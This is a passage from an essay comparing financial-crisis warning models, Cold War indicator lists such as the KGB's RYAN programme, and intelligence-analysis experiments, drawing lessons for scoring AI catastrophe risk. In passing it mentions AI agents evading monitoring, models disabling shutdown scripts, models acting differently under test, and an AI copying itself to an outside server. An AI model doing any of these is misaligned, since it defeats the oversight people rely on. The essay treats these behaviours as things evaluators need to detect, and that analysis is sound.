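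Berg and Pattillo also tested a rival method, a *probit regression*, which estimates the probability of a crisis directly from the measurements instead of first turning each one into a signal. An existing probit model did worse than the signals approach. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual rankings, weak enough that it could be due to chance. They then built their own probit, using the same data and definition of a crisis as the signals approach, and it generally gave better forecasts. A later review, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, describes the improvement as only slight. While building the model, Berg and Pattillo found little support for the idea that crossing a particular threshold matters in itself, which is a reason for AI evaluators to report scores as well as threshold crossings.

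A more elaborate model, by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, did worst. It had explained 69% of the variation in how hard Mexico's 1994 crisis hit 20 other countries. It had six fitted weights besides the constant, or about three countries per weight, far fewer than Dawes recommends. When Berg and Pattillo applied several versions of it to 1997, none explained more than 5% of the variation in the rankings. Berg and Pattillo were confident that "future papers will predict past crises", but thought even the best models might have limited power to predict new ones.

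The later record is mixed too. International Monetary Fund staff began tracking several warning models in 1999. In *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005) report that one long-range model did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on a second was unclear, and two short-range private-sector models generally did poorly. The first result matters because a mediocre model can still be worth using if the alternatives are worse.

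### What could stand in for an AI catastrophe

Researchers could set the weights of these scores, convert their totals into probabilities and find their mistakes because they knew the outcomes. The hospital studies that developed scores with statistical methods had a median of 396 patients with the outcome being predicted. The currency data included about 70 crises, and the system still missed most of the later crises. There has been no large-scale AI catastrophe to learn from.

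A clean record doesn't reveal much about the size of the risk. Suppose companies have released 30 leading models without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent risk. The chance of getting through all 30 safely is 97% if that risk was 0.1%, 74% if it was 1% and 21% if it was 5%. The record counts somewhat against 5% but can barely distinguish the other two. It also says little about future models that can do things these ones could not. (Forecasters have other methods for events without precedent, but those rely on judgement as well as data.)

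Dawes recommends equal weights even when nobody can measure the outcome, and gives an example from Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet in 1974. Critics objected that it would cause worse injuries. Researchers asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, the researchers made them equal. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the current one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it.

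AI policymakers could choose between safety measures in the same way, but the sum only identified the better bullet. Nobody needed it to predict how many people the police would injure. Critics say that sums might fail on more important, long-term outcomes. Dawes replies that these critics had had 25 years to produce an example and had failed. His reply is a fair challenge to anyone who would rather trust an expert's intuition, but it doesn't justify reading the total as a probability.

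Smaller outcomes, such as later confirmation that a model has a dangerous ability, could provide some of the missing data. A developer could record every warning, such as "we can't rule out that this model can find unknown flaws in critical systems", and check a year later whether the model had done so. After a few hundred cases, it could report how often each kind of warning had proved right. Such checks are sometimes possible, since OpenAI settled the question for Astra within weeks.

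The check would have to be independent of the score, so a second hacking test much like the first would not be enough. Developers would also have to follow up on models they hadn't flagged, or they wouldn't find out what their warnings had missed. And confirming that a model has an ability wouldn't show how likely that ability is to cause harm.

Incidents in real use are closer to actual harm. Zhang's coding logs, for example, contained roughly 170 severe cases of agents evading monitoring, which is more than the minimum of 100 events that Gerry and colleagues set for hospital scores but fewer than the 200 they prefer. Researchers could score models before release, predict how often each would evade monitoring, and compare the predictions with logs like these. They would need logs from many models, because even a thousand sessions with one model reveal little about whether the score works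 for others.

Incidents are a biased sample, however, because they come mainly from models that companies thought safe enough to use. Dawes describes the same problem in graduate admissions, where researchers learn only how the accepted students turned out. Students with low test scores usually got in because something else in their file was impressive, so test scores seem to predict success less well among accepted students than they would among all applicants. Likewise, a company might release a highly capable model only if its safeguards were unusually strong. Capability could then seem harmless in the incident records, even though it would be dangerous without those safeguards.

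Warnings can also change the outcomes they are meant to predict. Berg and Pattillo note that governments might react to a signal and avoid a crisis, so a warning system could stop working once its makers published it. If an AI company responds to a high score by restricting a model, and no incident follows, the score will look like a false alarm in the records. Researchers would need to record the response along with the score, and compare models that had similar scores but different restrictions.

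The most serious limitation is that the systems with the most incidents may not be the ones most likely to cause a catastrophe. A more capable system can have fewer incidents and still be more dangerous, like the newer model that made fewer but more damaging mistakes. In that case, even a score that predicted incidents perfectly would rank the systems in the wrong order. Incident records alone can't reveal this error, because estimating how likely an incident is to grow into a catastrophe would require records of catastrophes.

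## What Cold War warning systems did with indicator lists

Cold War intelligence services also had to warn of an unprecedented catastrophe, a surprise nuclear attack by one superpower on the other. Like people who track AI risk today, they kept lists of warning signs. Experienced American analysts learned not to use the lists as scores. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, compiled a very long list and built a computer model that reduced the danger to a single number. By 1984 that number was close to its critical level, though the United States was not planning an attack.

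### From scenario to warning

Warning analysis works in a cycle. Analysts start with a scenario, such as an invasion, and list what the attacker would have to do first. Spies, diplomats and satellite operators look for those steps. The analysts compare what they find with what is normal, then warn the officials who can act. They use what happens next to revise the list.

Grabo dates the first American indicator lists to about 1948. Their compilers drew on what any country must do before a war, what a particular enemy's military doctrine requires, and what that enemy did in its latest crisis. For example, American analysts refined their lists after learning how the Soviet Union called up reserves and moved supplies when it invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968.

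The same invasion showed how hard it is to infer timing from a sign. Some Soviet units moved to the border in early May and waited there for three months. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on May 9 and then had to give it back. All the Soviet preparations to crush the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days. Early indicator lists sorted signs into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but most later lists dropped these categories because they could mislead.

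Grabo writes that ticking off items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the listed actions, and collectors will see only a fraction of those. Suppose a list has 300 items, an attack would involve 90 of them, and collectors would notice 30. The score just before the attack would be 10%, which sounds reassuring. The last steps before an attack are also among the least likely to be detected in time, so not seeing them is weak evidence of safety. Grabo would still list them in case a collector happens to detect one.

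She gives far more weight to some signs than to others. A large and unusual build-up of forces is often the best single indication that a country means to attack, because countries rarely pay for one without expecting to use it. She calls an attack in such cases probable, not certain. She also thinks a plain description of the forces often gives officials a better sense of the danger than a string of estimates that leaves out the military details.

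Ambiguous evidence causes more trouble before a war than during one. Grabo describes analysts who offered far-fetched innocent explanations for troop movements that they would have understood at once in wartime. Some played down evidence of a build-up, or did not report it, because they thought an attack unlikely. An analyst who does this counts the low base rate of attacks twice, first when choosing which evidence to pass on and again when judging what it means.

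During a crisis, analysts also received a flood of situation reports that repeated two-day-old information. Grabo advised them to keep the original reports, discard summaries that added nothing, and file each item under the date the event happened rather than the date the report arrived. This prevents some double counting and shows which events occurred together.

### The KGB's catalogue of signs

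In May 1981 the KGB secretly told its senior managers to watch for American preparations for a surprise attack. The effort became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Schaefer, Jones and Fischer reconstruct it in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, largely from the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, which helped the KGB collect signs of these preparations.

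The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) divides the signs into five categories: political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. Officers were to look for crowded parking at the White House, officials leaving receptions early, former presidents arriving in Washington, banks moving money to Switzerland, museums closing and mass slaughter of livestock by farmers.

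Governments preparing for war keep their staff late, so a full car park at night was a reasonable sign to watch. Schaefer and colleagues mention US Army training materials suggesting that someone could have predicted the 1991 attack on Iraq from the pizza deliveries to the Pentagon. But a full car park was weak evidence of a nuclear attack in particular, because officials also work late during budget disputes and hostage crises.

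By 1986 the catalogue had 292 indicators. The Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) lists 226 of them, or 77%, as "covered". This means that the Stasi had some way of watching for those signs, with varying success, not that it had seen them, so the 77% is easy to misread as a very high score. According to the same report, there was no reliable way to monitor America's strategic nuclear forces, which would have carried out the attack.

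As far as anyone knows, the KGB never turned the catalogue into an additive score. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, finds no evidence that the KGB or the Stasi ranked or weighted the indicators or had a method for adding them up. He also can't tell whether any particular number of indicators would have led them to predict an attack. In 1986 the Stasi was still planning to work out which indicators were the most informative. Without weights or a rule for combining them, an officer who had received reports of forty indicators would have had to rely on his own impression.

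A tally of the catalogue would have been badly inflated because its entries overlap. Seven concern blood donation, including publicity, rural collection, mobile stations and staff training, and a single Red Cross campaign could have triggered most of them. Extra guards at military bases appear once for American forces and again, in nearly the same words, for the other NATO armies.

The catalogue also treats large military exercises as a sign of attack, though armies hold them regularly in peacetime. Another entry treats the cancellation of scheduled exercises at missile sites as a sign of attack too. A few entries do exclude activity that is part of a large exercise.

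In 1986 the Stasi proposed additions that made this problem worse. It wanted to count both more and less travel between West Germany and West Berlin as signs, which can make sense if any departure from normal is suspicious. But it also wanted to count both increased activity by Western intelligence services and their efforts to keep to the usual routine when other events suggested that activity should increase. These can't both be evidence of an attack, because one is the absence of the other.

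The catalogue had no section for signs that an attack was *not* coming. Its compilers started from the hypothesis of a surprise attack and looked for whatever might accompany one. Fischer suspects they were reusing lessons from Hitler's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union and assumed the West would prepare as the Soviet bloc would, by storing oil and meat.

The KGB knew about some of these weaknesses. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a warning from KGB general Lev Shapkin about being deceived by a large number of indicators. Shapkin said that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not trigger every indicator. He wanted the list to include only steps that an attacker could not skip. The catalogue that Stasi officers circulated later that month was 40 pages long.

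### Officers who had to find something

The best account of how the signs were collected is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. The report was top secret, and the public version still has many passages blacked out.

In February 1983, KGB headquarters ordered its offices in NATO countries to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. In principle this was a good rule, since the reports would have recorded when indicators were absent as well as when they were present. But officers in London could tell that Moscow wanted alarming reports. The office sent them even though none of the political officers who worked on RYAN there believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken.

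In March 1984, Moscow singled out for praise a report on a local campaign for blood donors. Another report described a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a base in England. The officers had found the story in a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked strategically important. KGB field reports usually didn't name their sources, so a reader in Moscow could easily have mistaken a repeated news story for secret intelligence confirming that story. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a cycle in which the leaders' fears produced more reports, which added to those fears.

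Pressure like this removes most of a report's value as evidence. Suppose officers who are free to stay silent send a worrying report in 60% of the fortnights before an attack and 20% of other fortnights, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If officers who feel obliged to find something send one in 95% of fortnights before an attack and 90% of the others, the ratio falls to 1.06. Starting from a 1% probability of attack, ten such reports in a row should raise it to only 1.7%, even if they are independent. Someone in Moscow who still gave each report a ratio of 3 would put the probability at 99.8%.

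The reporting continued after the fear of an attack had faded. The Stasi files include monthly summaries of the signs up to April 1989, when the Cold War was ending. A summary from September 1987 discusses the elimination of NATO missiles under a title about signs of a sudden nuclear attack. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, said that RYAN had come to consist of regular reports that one country or another did not intend to bomb the Soviet Union in the next few days.

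### A single number for the danger

The KGB had developed its computer model in the 1970s as a separate project. The Advisory Board calls both the model and the collection of signs VRYAN, for "surprise nuclear missile attack", but here VRYAN means only the model. It combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data to compare the overall power of the Soviet Union with that of the United States. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date.

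The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet power | What it meant |
| --- | --- |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The KGB's VRYAN model was much closer to an additive score than the catalogue was, but it measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. The KGB connected the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, which was already some evidence against this assumption. Because the model started from the assumption, adding more data could not test it.

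The model's result could also fall to its critical level for harmless reasons. If Soviet power stayed the same and American power grew by an eighth, the result would fall from 45 to 40. A long economic boom in the United States might have contributed to this without making an attack more likely.

The choice of data made this worse. The factors were reportedly based on what the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. Soviet planners supplied figures on labour supply, natural resources and currency reserves, for example. These matter in a long war, but they are poor evidence of whether a government is about to launch missiles.

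The Soviet leaders did have a weakness to worry about. In American simulations designed to approximate the model, Soviet forces hit by a surprise attack could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their plans required. The damage an attack would have done was a good reason to protect missiles and submarines, but it doesn't show that an attack was likely.

It is unclear how much the number influenced the Politburo, the small group that ran the country. The KGB reportedly sent it regular results, and the Board suspects that a seemingly scientific figure appealed to leaders who had mostly trained as engineers. The Board's report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would strike first within weeks of falling below 40, but the surrounding text is blacked out. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the model.

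### How near war came in 1983

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet planners had long assumed that NATO would use a large exercise to hide the start of a war. But NATO held this one every year, so the exercise itself was almost no evidence of an attack, and only its unusual features could be informative. That year NATO tried out new release procedures and, on paper, moved its forces through every stage from normal readiness to general alert.

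The Soviet response was far larger than in earlier years. Soviet forces suspended nearly all flights for a week, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and flew nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them. The Advisory Board concluded that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to strike first or to counterattack. The head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, Leonard Perroots, advised against raising American readiness. The Board calls this advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him that the Soviets might really be afraid.

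Other evidence suggests less danger. American intelligence detected no large-scale preparations for war, though the Board doubts it would have. Schaefer and colleagues cite a private conversation in 1981 in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He added that he might be wrong. In May 1983 the Soviet foreign minister told the Politburo that he didn't think the Americans would dare use nuclear missiles without enough reason. Fischer concludes that Soviet leaders were nervous but not terrified.

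Much of the case for a near miss depends on a few people. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow had sent its European offices an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases during the exercise. Nobody has published the telegram, and his account is the only evidence of what it contained. The Board does cite another Warsaw Pact intelligence officer who was looking for information on a major NATO exercise at the time, which gives Gordievsky some support. But censors have removed many of the Board's sources, so readers often can't tell whether several claims come from the same person.

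It is also uncertain whether RYAN itself made war more likely. The blog Unredacted (2014) infers that it did, partly from Stasi and KGB concern about a lack of "clear-headedness" over the programme. But in Wolf's note, the word appears in a passage about training new staff and describes what the work requires. Shapkin's warning about being deceived by indicators is better evidence that the KGB feared false alarms, and the London reports are better evidence that RYAN produced them.

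The Board believes that the fear had begun to fade by the middle of 1984, and suggests that this was partly because the expected attack hadn't come and the huge search had found no concrete preparations. If so, Soviet leaders may finally have given some weight to missing signs. Fischer objects that the KGB was expanding RYAN at the time, with a new division and funding for 300 positions. Both may be right, since an organisation can keep hiring for a programme after its officers have stopped believing in it.

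### Warnings that Americans missed

The American side made the opposite mistake. In May and August 1984, intelligence analysts told the president that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. The Board had more evidence by 1990, but it thought that even the 1984 evidence had not justified such confidence.

One of the analysts' errors was to treat signs they hadn't observed as absent. They reasoned that if the Soviets had been seriously worried during Able Archer, American intelligence would have detected more preparations. But when the analysts had no information about a Soviet unit, they had assumed it was at normal readiness. They learned only well after the exercise that some Soviet forces had been at heightened readiness. Officials later told the Board that American technical systems had not been set up to detect slower military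 and economic preparations.

The analysts also explained the Soviet actions one at a time, and judged each one's military or political purpose enough to account for it. Suppose there were six strange actions, each with a 70% chance of having an innocent explanation. If the explanations were unrelated, the chance that all six were innocent would be only 12%. If a single propaganda campaign would explain them all, that chance could be as high as 70%. The analysts needed to ask whether one campaign could account for all the actions.

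William Casey, the director of the CIA, raised this question in a memorandum to President Reagan in June 1984. He pointed out that some of the Soviet measures were expensive: the army had stopped helping with the harvest, and factories had switched from tractors to tanks. Leaders who only want to frighten the West can give speeches at little expense, so a speech is almost as likely from a bluffing government as from a frightened one. Disrupting the harvest is stronger evidence of fear. Reagan found the memorandum alarming, but the August estimate repeated the conclusion from May.

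In the Korean War, warning failed at the last step of the cycle. According to Grabo, analysts who used indicators correctly forecast both North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 and China's later intervention. When one of them mentioned this at a meeting years later, a newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a good job, since nobody had believed them. Grabo is defending her own profession, and her story doesn't include how many false alarms the same analysts raised.

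Warning methods are hard to judge from cases like these. Grabo notes in *Warning Intelligence* that everyone remembers a disaster like Pearl Harbor, while a successful warning may go unnoticed because nobody can prove it prevented anything. Nobody can calculate a success rate from such a record, which is one reason psychologists have turned to controlled experiments with analysts.

### The Advisory Board's remedy

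For the most serious questions, the Board wanted analysts to describe each plausible explanation of the signs and rate both its rough probability, such as "slightly better than even", and the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. The Board did not recommend a longer list or a better count.

The Board gave three possible explanations for the war scare. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column goes slightly beyond the Board's discussion.

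| Explanation of Soviet behaviour | Probability | If NATO wrongly rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda to slow the American military build-up | 60% | NATO makes needless concessions |
| A power struggle or an excuse for economic failure | 25% | NATO misreads Soviet politics |
| Real fear of an American first strike | 15% | NATO frightens the Soviets further and may provoke a war |

Propaganda is the most likely explanation here, and an analyst who had to give one answer would choose it. But suppose a provocative exercise has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war if the Soviet fear is real. Given the 15% chance that it is real, the overall chance that the exercise starts a war is 0.3%. That is a large risk for an exercise that NATO could easily change. Counting the strange Soviet actions could not have led to this conclusion, because most of them fit more than one explanation.

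The Board distinguished this from a debate between rival teams and from an estimate too vague to commit to anything. It also endorsed a recommendation that analysts list the future events that would change their judgement. That gives indicators a different use. A sign such as the army ceasing to help with the harvest is valuable because it fits one explanation better than another, and analysts can decide which one before they see the sign.

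The method's probabilities are still judgements, and the true explanation may not be among those considered. Analysts could also use a terrible but very unlikely outcome to justify almost any precaution, unless they estimate its probability honestly and account for the precaution's drawbacks. But readers can see and dispute each of these judgements, which they couldn't do with the KGB's figure of 45.

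### What carries over to AI

AI safety tests have the same problem as exercises. Evaluators deliberately create situations in which a model might lie or resist shutdown, so the number of reports partly reflects how much testing they do. The Stasi rightly held that analysts can recognise an unusual sign only if they have kept a continuous record of what is normal, though it didn't always follow this principle. For AI, that means recording how often ordinary models show the same behaviour.

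Pressure to report could also distort AI warnings. If an office has to produce a fortnightly list of signs that AI is escaping control, its staff will find some, especially if their managers praise the alarming ones. By Casey's reasoning, OpenAI's pause of some of its training in August 2026 was better evidence of real concern than a public statement would have been, because the company gave up something valuable.

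AI evaluators can investigate deception in ways that Cold War analysts could not. A hostile government can plan false signals for years, and its enemies can't rerun a crisis to see what it would have done otherwise. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, but evaluators can run it thousands of times, change one sentence of the instructions or alter its internal activity. However, Cold War analysts knew that a foreign government had plans to discover, whereas a model that disables its shutdown script may only have misread its instructions.

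Cold War analysts also had a better idea of what to look for than people who make lists for AI. An invading army needs fuel, ammunition and orders, and analysts had watched several countries prepare for war. People who make lists for AI have the first of Grabo's three kinds of knowledge, reasoning about what a disaster would require, and part of the second, because they know something about how models work. They have almost none of the third, because there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. The KGB had no nuclear attack to study either, and it seems to have relied on the invasion of 1941 instead.

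American analysts could revise their indicator lists after Korea, Hungary and Czechoslovakia because each crisis showed which preparations had mattered. Evaluators can learn some of the same lessons from AI incidents, but most have been small, and the systems involved are soon out of date. There may also be less to observe before a disaster. Soviet divisions waited near the Czechoslovak border for three months, while an AI system with the right access might copy itself to an outside server in hours. A list of final preparations would then be of little use, so evaluators would have to look for earlier signs, such as whether the system has that access and whether anyone is monitoring it.

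## Experiments on how analysts combine evidence

In an experiment, psychologists can test how well analysts combine evidence, because they supply the evidence and can calculate the right answer. The Cold War record doesn't allow this test, since nobody knows what the right probability of war was in 1983. Many of the psychologists' experiments have tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), an unusual additive scoring method that the American and British governments recommend to their intelligence analysts.

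### A score made only of objections

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He believed that analysts tend to settle on a favourite explanation and rely on evidence that fits it, and he designed ACH to counter this *confirmation bias*.

The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell, the analyst rates how well the evidence fits the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings in each column, and the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero ranks as the most likely. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence.

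| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of negative ratings only | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of all ratings | +6 | 0 |

B wins, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A and almost nothing supports B. Suppose the first four pieces would each have a 90% chance of appearing if A were true, and the fifth a 10% chance. If B were true, the chances would be 50% for each of the three neutral pieces, 70% for the piece that slightly supports B and 30% for the piece against it. If the pieces are independent, all five together are about 2.5 times as likely under A as under B. If A and B were the only possibilities and equally likely beforehand, A would have a 71% chance of being true.

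A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but one report will rarely refute a claim such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon". Counting only the objections to such a claim therefore leaves out useful evidence for it. A checklist of AI warning signs that counts only hits makes the opposite mistake, because it leaves out the evidence against the risk.

ACH totals also depend on how readily an analyst gives a −2. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against hypothesis B.

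| Analyst | Ratings against B | Total for A | Total for B | Ranked as more likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, who gives −2 readily | −2, −2, −2 | −5 | −6 | A |
| Y | −2, −2, −1 | −5 | −5 | Tie |
| Z, who rarely gives −2 | −1, −1, −1 | −5 | −3 | B |

The analysts agree about the evidence but reach three different conclusions. (The paper swaps the results for X and Z, which doesn't affect the argument.)

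### A test with fifty analysts

A 2009 US government guide calls analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) highly effective for large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the guide cites no evidence for this. They recruited 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience, and randomly assigned half to learn ACH and then use it. The other half worked however they liked and received the training afterwards.

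The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detainee belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of twelve characteristics, such as having a job or practising a religion, was in each tribe. The detainee had six of the characteristics and lacked the other six.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the twelve characteristics alone | Correct probability |
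| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acanda (hostile) | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango (friendly) | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda (hostile) | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo (friendly) | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The correct probabilities come from Bayes' rule and treat the characteristics as independent within each tribe. ACH has no step for base rates, which matters here because someone who used only the characteristics would conclude that the detainee was most likely an Acanda, when that is the least likely answer.

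| Measure | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Total probability given to the four tribes | 177% | 154% |
| Total given to "friendly" and "hostile" | 95% | 98% |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct one | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between how useful the analyst thought each clue was and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

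The trained analysts were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less coherent. The detainee belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have totalled 100%, and the trained analysts' totals were further off. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from ACH reducing the average error by 2 points to increasing it by 11, so a large benefit is unlikely. Neither group did well, given that random numbers would have had an average error of 33 points.

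ACH made analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful, but it didn't improve their probabilities. Untrained analysts who judged the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, while among trained analysts the two were almost unrelated.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied what the analysts wrote while they worked. The paper covers the same experiment and the same 50 people as the 2018 one, so the two shouldn't count as independent results. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps of ACH, and most used supporting evidence that they were supposed to ignore. Of the untrained analysts, 80% drew up a table similar to the one used in ACH without being told to. The experiment is therefore a better test of teaching people ACH than of the scoring rule, which many of the trained analysts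 did not apply strictly.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' answers afterwards. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to total 100%, changing them as little as possible. For example, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% total 120% and become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the gain from averaging could be achieved with the answers of just three analysts.

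The 61% reduction in error is less impressive than it sounds, because Mandel and colleagues found that correcting and averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar proportion. The average of enough random answers approaches 25% for every tribe, which has an error of about 14 points. An analyst who ignored all twelve clues and repeated the base rates would have had an error of about 10 points, nearly as low as that of the corrected average of fifty analysts.

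Averaging the answers of larger groups of analysts ranked the four tribes more accurately, but averaging larger groups of random answers did not, so the analysts' answers contained some real information. The size of the improvement might differ in another task, since all the results depend on a single detainee.

### Vague evidence and a sideways table

Real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH with vaguer evidence on 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They had a background check with one answer marked "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants with ratings such as "completely reliable" or "reliability cannot be judged".

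The participants had first said what probability each of these phrases meant to them. Karvetski and Mandel applied Bayes' rule to each person's numbers and compared the result with that person's answers. ACH made no significant difference to how closely the two matched. Both groups were far too cautious. Their own numbers implied probabilities that were on average 33 percentage points away from 50%, but their answers, adjusted to total 100%, were only 13 points away.

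Each case also had a second version that swapped the evidence for "gang member" and "street artist", so a consistent person would have swapped the two probabilities. The ACH users missed this by an average of 22 points and the others by 18, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The ACH users had seen only a one-slide introduction to the method, so better training might have helped them. But the British analysts had taken their organisation's own course, and it did not make them more accurate.

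The ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If an informant is right only half the time, their claim that the suspect is a gang member is no evidence either way. The participants still tended to rate such claims as favouring whichever answer the informant gave. These claims had about a third of the effect of claims from a perfectly reliable source. Someone filling in an AI checklist could make the same mistake by giving partial credit to a test that dangerous and safe models fail equally often.

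Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment, which they ran with a colleague, that bears on double counting. ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so more when the overlap was more obvious. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that people copied the same pattern of ratings from one row to the next. If so, pointing out that two AI warning signs overlap may not stop people from counting them twice, and the list's makers may have to merge them.

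The layout of the table can also affect judgement. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), 161 university staff and students chose between two hypotheses. The first had more evidence for it than the second (9 points to 6), but also much more evidence against it (10 points to 4). Choosing the first suggested that a person had considered only the supporting evidence. With the standard ACH table, 62% chose it, as did 67% of those who read the same information as text. With the table turned on its side, so that each hypothesis had its own row, only 39% did.

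The same researchers then gave standard tables to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About 66% weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% relied on support alone and 15% relied on objections alone, as ACH prescribes. So most did not show the bias that ACH is supposed to cure, at least in this form. The test was limited because the researchers had already decided which evidence supported which hypothesis. An analyst might weigh a completed table fairly but still be biased when filling one in.

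### The case for keeping the table

Defenders of ACH say it has aims besides accurate probabilities. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) explains that such methods are also meant to improve teamwork and document the reasoning behind a judgement. Heuer argued that a table lets analysts with different specialties combine their knowledge and find exactly where they disagree. An official who doubts the conclusion can look up the rating that caused it, which is impossible with only a score of 6/10.

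The table also makes analysts consider more than one explanation. If a model has disabled its shutdown script, an AI evaluator could label one column "it is pursuing its own goals" and another "it misread the instruction". The evaluator then has to judge how well each piece of evidence fits the innocent explanation, which isn't required when using a list of danger signs.

The experiments can't show whether ACH helps people think of more explanations, because the researchers supplied all the hypotheses. In response to critics who call the task artificial, Mandel and colleagues say they see no reason why a method that failed with clear evidence should work better with murky evidence. Their reply is a good argument against trusting the totals, but not against using the table as a record.

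Analysts can keep the ACH table and change the arithmetic. A British government handbook already tells ACH users to ask, "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would the evidence be?" An analyst who wrote that probability in each cell could use Bayes' rule to combine the cells with a base rate, if the rows were independent.

### Splitting a danger into parts

The British analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to 154% or 177%, but their probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile" added up to nearly 100%. This is an example of the *unpacking effect*, in which people judge a possibility to be more likely in total when someone splits it into parts. In an earlier study by Mandel, students estimated either the overall chance of terrorism or the separate chances of attacks by Al Qaeda and by others. The two separate estimates added up to 2.4 times the overall estimate.

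One explanation, called support theory, is that people judge a possibility by how strong the evidence for it seems compared with the evidence for its alternatives. When people are asked about each tribe separately, the clues that fit that tribe stand out, and the same clue can raise the estimates for several tribes. The theory predicts that estimates for two opposite possibilities will still total 100%. The British analysts' estimates roughly did, but Karvetski and Mandel found totals of 113% to 121% for "gang member" and "street artist", with the highest totals where the evidence was strongest.

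The effect could inflate estimates of AI risk. Suppose a group of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% when asked about it as a whole. If the effect were as large as in the terrorism study, their separate estimates for catastrophes caused mainly by hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and anything else would total 24%, even though their evidence was the same.

These experiments examined the probabilities people assign to hypotheses, not lists of indicators, and someone who only ticks boxes never states a probability. But the effect could still influence experts when they decide how many points each sign deserves, or readers when they judge the overall danger from a list of forty separate ways for AI to go wrong. A longer list could then seem more alarming even if its makers had only split the old entries into smaller ones.

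The higher estimate can be right, since a detailed list can remind people of a danger they had forgotten. Parts can also overlap. For example, an AI system that escapes control by hacking counts as both a loss of control and a cyberattack. When parts overlap, their probabilities should add up to more than the probability of the whole. A sensible check is to ask experts to estimate the whole as well as the parts and explain any gap.

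### The CIA's trials of Bayes' rule

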